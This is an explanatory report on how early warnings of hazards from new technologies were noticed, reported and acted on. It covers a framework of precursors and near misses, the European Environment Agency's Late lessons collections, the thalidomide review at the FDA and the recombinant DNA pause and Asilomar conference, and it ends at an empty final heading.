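# Early warnings of hazards from new technology, and whether they were accepted in time

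## What counts as an early warning and what it means to accept one

An early warning is a sign that a technology can cause serious harm, and it comes before experts and authorities agree that the danger exists. The sign may be a close call, a small injury, an odd side effect or a calculation. The first reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. Yet a century later Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then head of the European Environment Agency, wrote in the preface to its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) that many thousands of Europeans would die over the next fifty years of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing asbestos dust. When the delay is that long, it matters whether the warning was weak, hidden, or public but without effect. The everyday term "warning signs" doesn't distinguish these cases.

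### The basic terms

Suppose a landlord installs a new model of gas boiler in a block of flats. The exhaust leaves through a flue, a pipe to the outside, and if the flue blocks or comes loose, carbon monoxide can collect in the bedrooms and kill people in their sleep. A hazard is a way in which a technology can cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so yet, so this hazard exists from the day the boiler is installed.

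A caretaker then finds that a joint in the flue has worked loose. This is a precursor, an event or finding that shows part of the path to a serious accident before the whole path has occurred. Some weeks later the joint comes apart at night and fumes fill a bedroom, but the tenant has left her window open and wakes up well. This is a near miss, or close call, an event that only luck or a remaining safeguard kept from causing serious harm. "Incident" is the broadest term. It covers any unwanted event worth recording, including both that night and the headaches another tenant has had since the autumn. Usage varies between fields. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, uses "near miss" for a potentially harmful event that came without a warning and did no harm, so the term there describes the forecaster's performance as well as the event.

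Recognition is the point at which experts and authorities generally agree that a hazard exists, usually after serious harm or a direct measurement, such as a tenant's death or an inspector's meter showing carbon monoxide in the bedrooms. Acceptance can come much earlier. A body able to act accepts a signal when it treats the signal as evidence of a hazard and changes something because of it. A landlord does this if he shuts down a boiler because it has a loose joint and his tenants have headaches. If the headaches turn out to come from fresh paint and the joint was harmless, he has acted on a false alarm and left his tenants without heat for a week.

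Because acceptance comes before general agreement, it has to rest on weaker evidence. The European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes a scale of evidence that runs from "a scientific suspicion" of harm to proof "beyond all reasonable doubt". It argues that the point on the scale at which a regulator should act depends on how complex the system is, how much protection people want and the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

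Believing a warning is not enough to count as accepting it. Ethinyloestradiol, a hormone in the contraceptive pill, reaches rivers through sewage works and contributes to intersex traits in male fish. In 2004 the Environment Agency of England and Wales judged the evidence strong enough to start considering controls. The European Commission proposed to regulate the hormone eight years later, in 2012, but an amendment put off any decision on a limit until at least 2016. According to the European Environment Agency's 2013 summary, this was partly because of the cost of removing parts-per-trillion levels of the hormone at sewage works.

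### Close calls, small harms and predictions

Early signals come in three main kinds, and people have different grounds for doubting each. The first kind, a physical close call, leaves little doubt that the accident can happen, because most of the steps leading to it have just occurred. James Phimister, Vicki Bier and Howard Kunreuther report in *Flirting with Disaster* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2005) that tyres had burst and pierced the fuel tanks on five earlier Concorde flights before the crash of 2000. People can still doubt how near the disaster was, and after a run of harmless repeats they tend to decide it was not very near. O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, had partly failed on a number of earlier occasions. Foam and other debris had struck the shuttle on many flights before the loss of Columbia, and NASA managers knew it.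 The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern "the normalization of deviance", in which each repeat without an accident made the system look sturdier than it was.

The tenant's headaches belong to a second kind of warning, a minor harm that hints at a larger one. In the 1950s and 1960s, vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, damaged the skin and bones of workers and the livers of laboratory animals. A rare liver cancer was later found in workers. Such a link is hard to be sure of, because headaches have many causes and a skin complaint does not obviously point to cancer. Still, the first harm that doctors find is often not the worst. Researchers identified asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer from asbestos in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960. The European Environment Agency editors call this "harm expansion" and give tobacco, lead, radiation and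 the industrial chemicals known as PCBs as further examples. They add that researchers found harm from all of these at lower and lower doses. Since these examples all proved dangerous, they don't show how often minor complaints are followed by nothing worse.

A prediction from theory can come before any harm. For example, an engineer may calculate that a flue is too narrow for a new burner while every tenant still feels fine. Hartmut Grassl and Bert Metz, who wrote the climate chapter of the European Environment Agency volume, date the first scientifically credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897, long before anyone could measure the warming. Such a prediction gives the most time to act but requires the most trust, because there is no injured person or broken part to show a sceptic. Theory can also be wrong. In Minamata, the Japanese town where a chemical plant's mercury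 waste poisoned people who ate the local fish, a mother suspected that mercury had reached her son in the womb. Experts dismissed the idea because the medical consensus was that the placenta kept mercury out.

### From signal to response

A signal has to pass through five steps to produce a response. Someone has to notice it, someone has to record it, the record has to reach a person or body with the power to act, and that person or body has to judge it to be a warning and then act on it. In the block of flats, the caretaker sees the loose joint, writes it in the log and sends the log to the landlord, who reads the entry as a danger to life and shuts the boiler off. He could as easily have read it as a maintenance chore. A signal can stop at any step. Zbigniew Kundzewicz's chapter for the European Environment Agency makes the same point about flood warnings, that one weak part can spoil a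 system whose other parts are excellent.

Leaded petrol shows how a signal can fail at the first step, being noticed. Experts warned of the health effects in 1925, when American companies were about to adopt the additive, but for decades almost nobody outside the industry studied it. Outsiders had little to notice until independent scientists began measuring lead in people's bodies in the 1960s and 1970s. Other signals are noticed but never recorded. Many precursors do no visible damage, as Phimister and colleagues point out, and only one or two people ever see them. If the caretaker tightens the joint and tells nobody, no one else can learn from it.

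The companies kept the early findings on vinyl chloride from other workers and from regulators. Some company experts had misgivings, but their employers at first ignored them. At Minamata the mother's suspicion reached people whose opinion counted, but they did not accept it. The last step failed with DBCP, a pesticide used against roundworms. By 1961 laboratory experiments had shown that it shrank the testicles of rodents and lowered their sperm counts. The manufacturers went on selling it, and in 1977 workers at a production plant began to worry that they could not father children.

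Jiménez Beltrán thought this last step mattered most. He wrote that in the 2001 volume's histories, a lack of political will seemed to be an even more important factor than the availability of trusted information, though he offered this as an impression and largely left readers to judge. That is plausible, but historians can only study signals that somebody wrote down, so they would miss any that were never passed on.

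The steps can repeat or occur out of order. A signal that stalls may start again from another source, as when a company physician noticed the liver cancers among vinyl chloride workers years after the first findings had been set aside. For each historical case that follows, this report tries to establish the step at which the signal stopped, or what carried it through.

### Who receives the signals

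Some signals reach a landlord. Those about aircraft, drugs or reactors mostly reach one of two institutions, certification or incident reporting.

Certification is formal approval that a product is safe enough to sell or use, and it normally includes a power to limit or withdraw the approval later. Whether a product is safe enough is a judgement. The European Environment Agency preface notes that European Union product law treats a product as safe if it presents no "unacceptable risks" in normal or foreseeable use. Before approval, the boiler's maker has to satisfy the certifier, who can withhold the certificate until the flue tests come back. Once the boiler is on sale, the burden of proof tends to reverse, and somebody has to show that it is dangerous to a certifier who has already approved it and a company with sales to protect. Unexplained headaches that would delay approval may not be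 nearly enough to revoke it. The European Environment Agency editors found a similar imbalance among manufacturers, who demanded strong proof that a product did harm but much less evidence that it was safe.

Regulators can also approve a product despite an existing warning. American authorities approved DBCP as a fumigant in 1964, three years after the rodent results. After 1977 US plants improved their controls, but sellers went on marketing the pesticide in Latin America, the Philippines and parts of Africa. Regulators do sometimes withdraw approval on early evidence. In 1994 French beekeepers began to report disoriented bees that hovered in front of the hive or failed to return to it. Gaucho, an insecticide that the German company Bayer sold as a seed coating, came under suspicion, and France eventually banned its use on sunflower and maize seed as a precaution. In the European Environment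 Agency volume, Laura Maxim and Jeroen van der Sluijs conclude that the case exposed serious weaknesses in how regulators had authorised Gaucho. The volume also includes Bayer's comments on their account.

Incident reporting collects signals from products already in use. In a mandatory system, the law obliges certain people or firms to report, usually with a penalty for failing to do so. After the failures of Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, the US Congress passed the TREAD Act, which requires makers of cars and car parts to report consumer complaints and warranty claims as well as accident data, with civil penalties of up to $15 million. In a voluntary system, the designers have to give people reasons to report. One is confidentiality. The system NASA runs for the American aviation regulator removes identifying details before a report enters the database. Another is feedback, as Phimister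 and colleagues warn that reports dwindle when staff never hear what became of them.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting overlap more than they seem to. A law can compel a carmaker to send in records it already keeps, but it cannot easily compel a mechanic to mention something only he saw. To that extent, Phimister and colleagues argue, reporting a precursor is voluntary even under a mandatory rule. They see a case for mandatory reporting where firms already gather the data, and suspect that the public may not accept a voluntary system after a disaster.

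Every reporting system also needs a threshold, the level of harm or risk at which an event must be reported. A high threshold keeps reports few and serious but misses some events that matter, while a low one overwhelms staff with trivial reports until they begin to doubt that the system is worth the trouble. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserved the word "precursor" for events that could lead to the meltdown of a reactor's core, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two, and relied on other channels for the rest. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, accepted reports of any safety-related event, and even ideas for improvement.

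The number of reports is a poor measure of safety unless one knows how they were collected. Railways automatically log every train that passes a red signal, so a rising count means the railway is getting less safe. In a new voluntary reporting system, a rise may only mean that staff have started to trust the system.

### Two collections of warnings

The largest attempt to learn from such histories is the pair of *Late lessons* volumes. For the first, in 2001, the agency asked specialists to write up fourteen cases, from fish stocks and medical X-rays to asbestos and mad cow disease. Each author had to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs and benefits. The editors drew twelve lessons, among them to fund long-term monitoring, to look for blind spots in the science and to act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". In most of the cases,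 misplaced certainty that no harm existed played a key role in the delay. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that all fourteen were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable example emerged.

The second volume added twenty case studies in 2013, and Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms was meant to fill that gap. An advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini (an academy of occupational and environmental health scientists) advised on the topics, and the authors worked through seven set questions. The editors concluded from the health cases that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" and that businesses had often been slow or obstructive.

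The European Environment Agency chose authors who had already worked extensively on their subjects, so they know the material but may also have a stake in it. Lennart Hardell, for example, co-wrote the chapter on mobile phones and brain tumours, in which his own group's studies are a main part of the evidence, and that hazard remains in dispute. The agency says the project illustrates how damaging and costly the neglect of precaution can be. Because the collection was built for that purpose, it is a good source on how warnings fail but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

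It does contain some successes. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, a repost of the agency's press release, says that five stories show the benefit of a quick response, but does not list them. Vinyl chloride is the clearest candidate, although the companies' own experts had begun to worry long before the liver cancer evidence was published. After publication, the global chemical industry responded very promptly. Companies paid for cancer testing and later complied with a large cut in the exposure limit. Their trade association greatly exaggerated the cost of compliance, but some of its own members took a more progressive line.

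AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) is a much smaller exercise, a web page written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger. It lists twelve examples from six fields outside artificial intelligence, from nuclear power to medical experiments on people. Heninger was interested in politics, so he picked events that activists used to argue for controls. His list therefore includes full disasters such as Chernobyl, which in this report's terms is an accident rather than a precursor. (Some writers on AI likewise reserve "warning shot" for events that do large-scale harm.) He rated each event for its relevance to the activists' cause and the harm it did, then noted which policies followed.

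Policy has not closely followed either rating. Heninger rated mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as having low relevance to genetically modified crops, yet opposition to these crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and a de facto EU moratorium followed. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory has led to no significant change in policy, although the pandemic killed millions. The evidence behind these pairings is thin. Heninger credits the moratorium to both mad cow disease and Dolly, so it is unclear whether either caused it. He also says he did not read some of his sources thoroughly.

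Mad cow disease appears in both collections. In the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone treat it as a hazard that official reassurances helped to hide. Heninger's list instead includes it as a warning sign about a technology unrelated to the outbreak.

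## Thalidomide: nerve damage reports that held up a drug approval in the United States

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. The company described it as non-toxic, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug disrupted the growth of unborn children. Some had hands or feet growing almost directly from the shoulders or hips, and others had malformed ears or hearts. Bren (2001), in an article for the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries. Only 17 were American, because the FDA had not approved the drug for sale. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled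 the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, partly because of a report that thalidomide damaged the nerves of adults.

### How the FDA approved drugs in 1960

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze, and sold it with cherry flavouring as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The 1906 law then in force did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe, so the government could only fine Massengill for a misleading name, because an elixir by definition contains alcohol and this one had none. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with getting the new law through Congress. Kelsey, then a research student in Chicago, had helped with the animal experiments that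 traced the deaths to the solvent.

Under the new law, a company filed an application containing its safety studies and the drug's composition, manufacturing method and proposed label. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer at the FDA each reviewed a part. If the agency did nothing within sixty days, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. Officials could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after offering a hearing.

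Reviewers usually took an easier course, writing to the company that its application was incomplete and listing the faults. The FDA then treated the application as withdrawn, and a new sixty-day period began when the company resubmitted it with more data. Any one of the three reviewers could hold up a drug this way. The weakness of the system was that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not respond in time. In an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and that she understood the deadline had once passed unnoticed.

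Kelsey could refuse thalidomide without proof that it was dangerous, although Scientific American's podcast episode *Was Thalidomide Safe?* presents her as needing it. The Act, whose text the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018) reproduces, required officials to refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if they had too little information to tell. Suspending a drug already on sale was harder, because officials had to find, after notice and a hearing, that new evidence showed it to be unsafe or that the company had made an untrue statement. Kelsey called withdrawal "quite a tedious procedure", which was a reason to settle every doubt before a drug went on sale.

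### Kelsey's questions

The Cincinnati company Richardson-Merrell, usually called Merrell, applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. Kelsey had joined the FDA a month earlier, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. But all three reviewers found problems. The long-term toxicity studies were too short, and many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Animals could swallow enormous doses without ill effect, but they absorbed the drug poorly, so the reviewers worried that an illness or another medicine that improved absorption might reveal toxic effects nobody had seen. On 10 November 1960 Kelsey sent her first letter declaring the application incomplete.

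The letter usually credited with stopping thalidomide appeared seven weeks later, in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December. In "Is Thalidomide to Blame?", Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, reported that four of his patients had developed numbness or prickling in the feet and then the hands, with cramps and poor muscle control. All had taken the drug nightly for more than a year, and they improved markedly when he stopped it. A postal strike delayed the journal, so Kelsey did not read the letter until late January or early February 1961. She and her colleagues wrote to Merrell at once, because a simple sleeping pill should not cause such symptoms.

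Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, had seen the note too. He telephoned several times that month but didn't mention it until 23 February, when Kelsey asked him directly and he admitted knowing of it. He then went to Europe and came back suggesting that the nerve damage was not very serious and might be due to poor diet. Kelsey wasn't persuaded and asked Merrell to question every American doctor who had given patients the drug for several months, which turned up more cases. In a letter on 25 May, which Murray thought slightly libellous, she wrote that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly.

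By that month, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey*, she had also concluded that a drug able to paralyse an adult's nerves would probably do more damage to an embryo. She had several reasons to think about pregnancy. During wartime research on malaria drugs, she had learned that pregnant rabbits broke down quinine less well than other rabbits, and that their embryos could not break it down at all. Doctors had recently found that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey reasoned that a drug given to a pregnant woman also reaches the unborn child, who might be exposed for up to nine months.

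Merrell had one study of pregnant women, all of them late in pregnancy, and was unwilling to carry out another. It offered to print a warning on the label instead. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to Washington to press its case. By Kelsey's account, they stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. Later that month Merrell asked to go ahead with labelling in time for Christmas, when sleeping pills sold best, and Kelsey refused again.

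### Where the drug was already on sale

Doctors in Germany and Britain had noticed the nerve damage much sooner. Grünenthal had received its first reports by 1959, and in February of that year Florence wrote to Distillers, the British distributor. Med-Chi's *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence* instead names Grünenthal as the company he contacted. It adds that he had taken the drug and felt the symptoms, and that the manufacturer told him the drug could not cause them. Distillers put a warning on its label in August 1960, a month before Merrell applied in the United States. Grünenthal added one the same year, but described the symptoms as allergic reactions that would go away when the patient stopped taking the drug. In some patients the symptoms were permanent. In May 1961 Grünenthal applied to make thalidomide prescription-only.

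The two companies had accepted the reports of nerve damage, but only as a manageable side effect in people who took the pills for a long time. Nobody with power over sales could demand more, because West Germany did not require clinical trials and Britain had no official body that approved ordinary medicines before sale. Women were still taking the drug when *Neuropathy After Intake of Thalidomide (Distaval)* (Fullerton and Kremer, 1961) appeared as a full paper on the condition in the *British Medical Journal* that September.

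Doctors learned of the birth defects separately from the nerve damage. Shortened limbs of this kind occur naturally in fewer than one baby in 100,000, so an obstetrician who saw a single case could put it down to chance. In April 1961 Karl Schulte-Hillen, a law student in Hamburg, had a son with shortened arms, six weeks after his sister had given birth to a child with similar arms. He consulted a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, who first suspected heredity. The two men then went from house to house interviewing families, looking for something the mothers had in common. According to Sydney University Press, Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, and he presented this at a conference on 18 November. (Bren gives the share as half, perhaps from an earlier stage of the inquiry.) Grünenthal disputed the finding, but the drug left the German market within days.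 On 16 December *The Lancet* published *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, a letter in which the Australian obstetrician William McBride (1961) reported severe defects in almost a fifth of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug. Distillers had stopped British sales two weeks before.

One reason for the delay was that people in Europe and the United States were each reassured by the apparent lack of harm on the other side of the Atlantic. Murray argued that any harm in pregnancy would already have shown up in Europe, where the drug was widely used. Some German doctors believed that Americans were taking it in large numbers. One of them, H. Weicker, set aside his suspicion of thalidomide because American hospitals reported hardly any such births. Kelsey said that a letter from the German firm had encouraged the mistake.

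West Germany had more than 2,500 affected babies, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Britain had over 400 and Canada over 150. East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, had none. The United States had only 17, though its population was more than three times Britain's.

The number of American cases could have been zero. Murray told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that the drug had been withdrawn in Germany, and Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. But a company did not need the FDA's consent to test a drug on people, and Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, as Bren reports. Nearly 20,000 patients took them, including several hundred pregnant women. Sales staff had told some of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA had a list of only thirty or forty investigators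 and assumed that it was complete. Merrell's first warning, in December, went to a limited group, and the agency did not have all the names until late April 1962. Kelsey traced ten of the American cases to trial tablets and at least seven to pills from abroad. She thought there were probably few others, but 17 is a minimum because some doctors kept no records and nobody could count the miscarriages.

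### New rules in the United States and Britain

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten the drug laws. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page, and on 10 October President Kennedy signed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962). A drug could no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Officials could require companies to submit animal tests before giving a new drug to people, and investigators had to obtain patients' consent unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests. Makers had to keep records and report on drugs already in use. Officials could now withdraw a drug if new evidence meant that it was no longer shown to be safe, without having to prove it unsafe. The Secretary could suspend a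 drug immediately if it posed an imminent hazard.

The best-known change required manufacturers to prove by well-controlled studies that a drug worked. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Before 1962 the FDA sometimes had to let a drug through even when it thought the company's evidence of benefit was too weak. This happened with a drug made by a firm called Hynson, whose case later reached the Supreme Court (the opinion is on FindLaw).

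In 1963 the British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under the physician Derrick Dunlop, to which companies submitted new medicines by agreement. In 1964 the committee sent doctors prepaid yellow cards for reporting suspected reactions. Reporting was voluntary and confidential and required no proof, and Dunlop promised that nobody would use the reports to discipline doctors. Under this scheme, Florence's 1959 report would have gone to a public committee instead of to the company selling the drug. But the scheme still relied on doctors to connect a reaction to a drug, and the obstetricians who delivered the babies harmed by thalidomide had mostly not made that connection.

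### How far the warning deserves the credit

Kelsey said later that she had been more concerned about nerve damage than about pregnancy, and that the news from Germany of babies with missing limbs surprised her. Nerve damage in adults was also weaker evidence of harm to a fetus than it seems in hindsight, because thalidomide deformed babies at doses that gave their mothers no symptoms beyond some drowsiness. Florence's letter discredited the claim that the drug was harmless, which made it reasonable to ask what else nobody had checked. Since the company had to prove the drug was safe, Kelsey did not have to be right about which harm it caused.

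Kevadon still came close to approval. Merrell was willing to state both the nerve damage and the lack of pregnancy data on its label, and people on both sides had discussed selling the drug with such a disclaimer. If the wording had satisfied Kelsey in the summer of 1961, the drug would probably have gone on sale months before Lenz spoke. The label would not have protected many women, because the drug harms the fetus in the first weeks of pregnancy, when some women do not know they are pregnant.

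Kelsey called the result a team effort, and the chemist and the pharmacologist also found faults in the application. But the clinical evidence was her responsibility, and Murray complained to her superiors, who could have given the file to someone more accommodating but kept her on it. In Canada, where officials allowed the same drug on to the market, more than 150 children were harmed by it. The American procedure is hard to call reliable, because the outcome depended on which new employee was given an "easy" application.

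### The cost of waiting

Murray also argued that thalidomide would save lives, because people killed themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, and it was very hard to do so with thalidomide. Kelsey saw "a grain of truth" in this but did not think it outweighed what was unknown about the drug. Economists later argued more generally that caution in approving drugs also kills people. Officials have reason to delay too much, because a regulator who approves a harmful drug faces grieving families and a Senate hearing, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely learn that it existed.

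In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss by comparing the years before and after the 1962 amendments. He found that the number of genuinely new drugs had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the share of useless ones had dropped. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equal to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who compared American with British approvals, found that many medicines reached British patients years earlier, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of these medicines, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

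Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The Yellow Card scheme had detected very little of this harm before doctors published their cases. Other drugs in the same class did save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell had a point about the class, though practolol was a bad example.

Peltzman's critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Henry Grabowski and colleagues reported in 1978 that the decline was steeper in the United States than in Britain, which suggests that the amendments explain only part of the fall. Critics also doubted that ineffective drugs had been rare. The FDA had outside panels review some 3,400 medicines it had approved on safety alone, and about 1,000 were eventually judged ineffective. Some of the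 lag came from a shortage of reviewers. Review times fell sharply after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more staff.

Peltzman's figures concern the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added in 1962. Kelsey held up thalidomide under the older safety rule. Her caution did little harm because the drug was a sedative that had substitutes, though it did some because the drug had other uses. When Merrell withdrew its application, it asked to continue three kinds of study, including one in cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with a register of patients and at least monthly pregnancy tests for sexually active women of childbearing age. Doctors have since used it against a cancer of the bone marrow.

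## Recombinant DNA: a research pause agreed before any accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium carrying this DNA copies it each time it divides, so researchers can grow as much of a single gene as they need. The bacterium most laboratories used, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut. In the early 1970s biologists feared that a strain carrying a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for cancer might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues around the world to stop some of these experiments. They had almost no data and knew of no injuries, whereas Frances Kelsey had a report of nerve damage when she was reviewing thalidomide.

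The worry began with a project to join DNA from *E. coli* to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led the work, and in 1971 his student Janet Mertz described it during a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, told her it was the most dangerous experiment anybody could do, then telephoned Berg to tell him the same. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he put the experiment off after consulting colleagues, most of whom were also critical. One of them, the biologist David Baltimore, recalled that they thought the probability of harm was small but couldn't argue that it was zero. Katja Grace (2015) collects the participants' recollections in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

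Accounts differ on whether Berg meant to put the hybrid into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he never planned to, while according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language history, his team did so. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who helped organise the later meetings, wrote in 1975 that inserting it was the next logical step but that Berg decided against it. Her account fits Berg's own memory of Pollack's call.

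### The letter of July 1974

Berg's hybrid had taken unusual skill and many enzymes to make. Then a student in his laboratory found an enzyme that made the job easy by cutting DNA so that the loose ends readily stick together. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used this approach to build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The plasmid made *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline.

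Boyer described the method that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Some listeners raised its hazards at once, and the next morning the attendees voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to make the request public. It appeared in *Science* in September, signed by the meeting's chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll.

The Academy's president turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance that their strain lacked, or a combination of resistances not already found in natural plasmids. Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses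 to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading.

Other recombinant work could continue. The committee asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to put fragments of ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, although it warned that many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. Richard Roblin, a committee member, recalled an argument for this milder treatment. Biologists had some idea how a tumour virus might behave inside a bacterium, whereas harm from an unknown stretch of animal DNA was conjecture. The committee was therefore most cautious where it knew most, which is a questionable response to uncertainty. It also had a practical reason to keep the list short, since other scientists would have been less willing to accept a longer one. Some members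 opposed any restriction on principle.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to appoint a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

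### The Asilomar conference

Before the meeting, two scientists who were to lead working groups wrote to colleagues for ideas about what might go wrong. One letter concerned a plan to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, so that hungry people could get calories from plant fibre. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that such bacteria might destroy the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease, including cancer. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, disagreed with such concerns and thought only laboratory workers were at risk. He wrote to Berg in September 1974 that DNA from different organisms must be recombining in nature all the time, even in the gut, and that any combination with an advantage would already be common.

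About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. The discussion needed expertise in infectious disease that most of them lacked, and it was often bitter. On the last evening the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the work hurt anyone. Berg recalled that some of the audience turned pale. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, warned repeatedly that if they did nothing the public would condemn them and the government would step in.

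The organisers had expected to lose a vote on their draft statement and planned not to hold one. Brenner asked for a show of hands anyway, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of it. The vote may have overstated support for the statement. Cohen, who voted against the organisers, said later that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. The organisers also edited the text after the vote, and Robert Sinsheimer, a participant, complained that the final version differed in several significant respects from the one he had voted on.

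Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the statement that June as *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*. In it they replaced the pause with precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference adopted two principles, that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants described four levels of physical containment for experiments of rising risk. They judged some other experiments feasible but too dangerous to attempt with the containment then available.

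### The NIH guidelines and how they loosened

An NIH committee then wrote the detailed rules. In July 1975 it overrode a subcommittee's draft, and 48 biologists petitioned the agency because they thought the new version substantially weaker. After more drafts and public hearings, the NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. (The National Library of Medicine gives July.)

The NIH assigned each type of experiment two kinds of precaution, one for the room and one for the bacterium. For the room, level P1 meant standard microbiological practice, and P2 added a few measures such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets. A P3 laboratory had to keep its air pressure below that of its surroundings, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 laboratories had airlocks, protective clothing and showers at the exit, like laboratories that handled the most dangerous known germs.

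Level EK1 required the bacterium to be K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a K-12 strain so weakened that, if it escaped, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the low survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

Nobody could say with much confidence which containment level an experiment needed. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who had attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could determine the reality "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment was a partial answer, because researchers could run the experiments behind barriers and find out whether they needed them. In 1977 Singer explained that, since the estimates were speculative, the levels should start high, be reviewed at least once a year, and come down only when substantial relevant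 information justified it.

The guidelines were soon relaxed. Berg told Grace that after a year or two of oversight, the general view was probably that they were unnecessary. Researchers had made huge numbers of hybrids without serious harm, and biologists learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, much as Davis had argued. By 1995 most recombinant experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. The NIH had modified the guidelines nearly thirty times by 2010.

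The agency had also sponsored a few experiments to measure the hazards, but Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, judged that they left some core questions unresolved. So the rules loosened largely because nothing bad had happened. The absence of harm was weak evidence while the bacteria were contained, but it grew stronger as containment was relaxed and there was still no sign of harm. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years and no documented hazard to public health.

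### Why researchers accepted a warning without an accident

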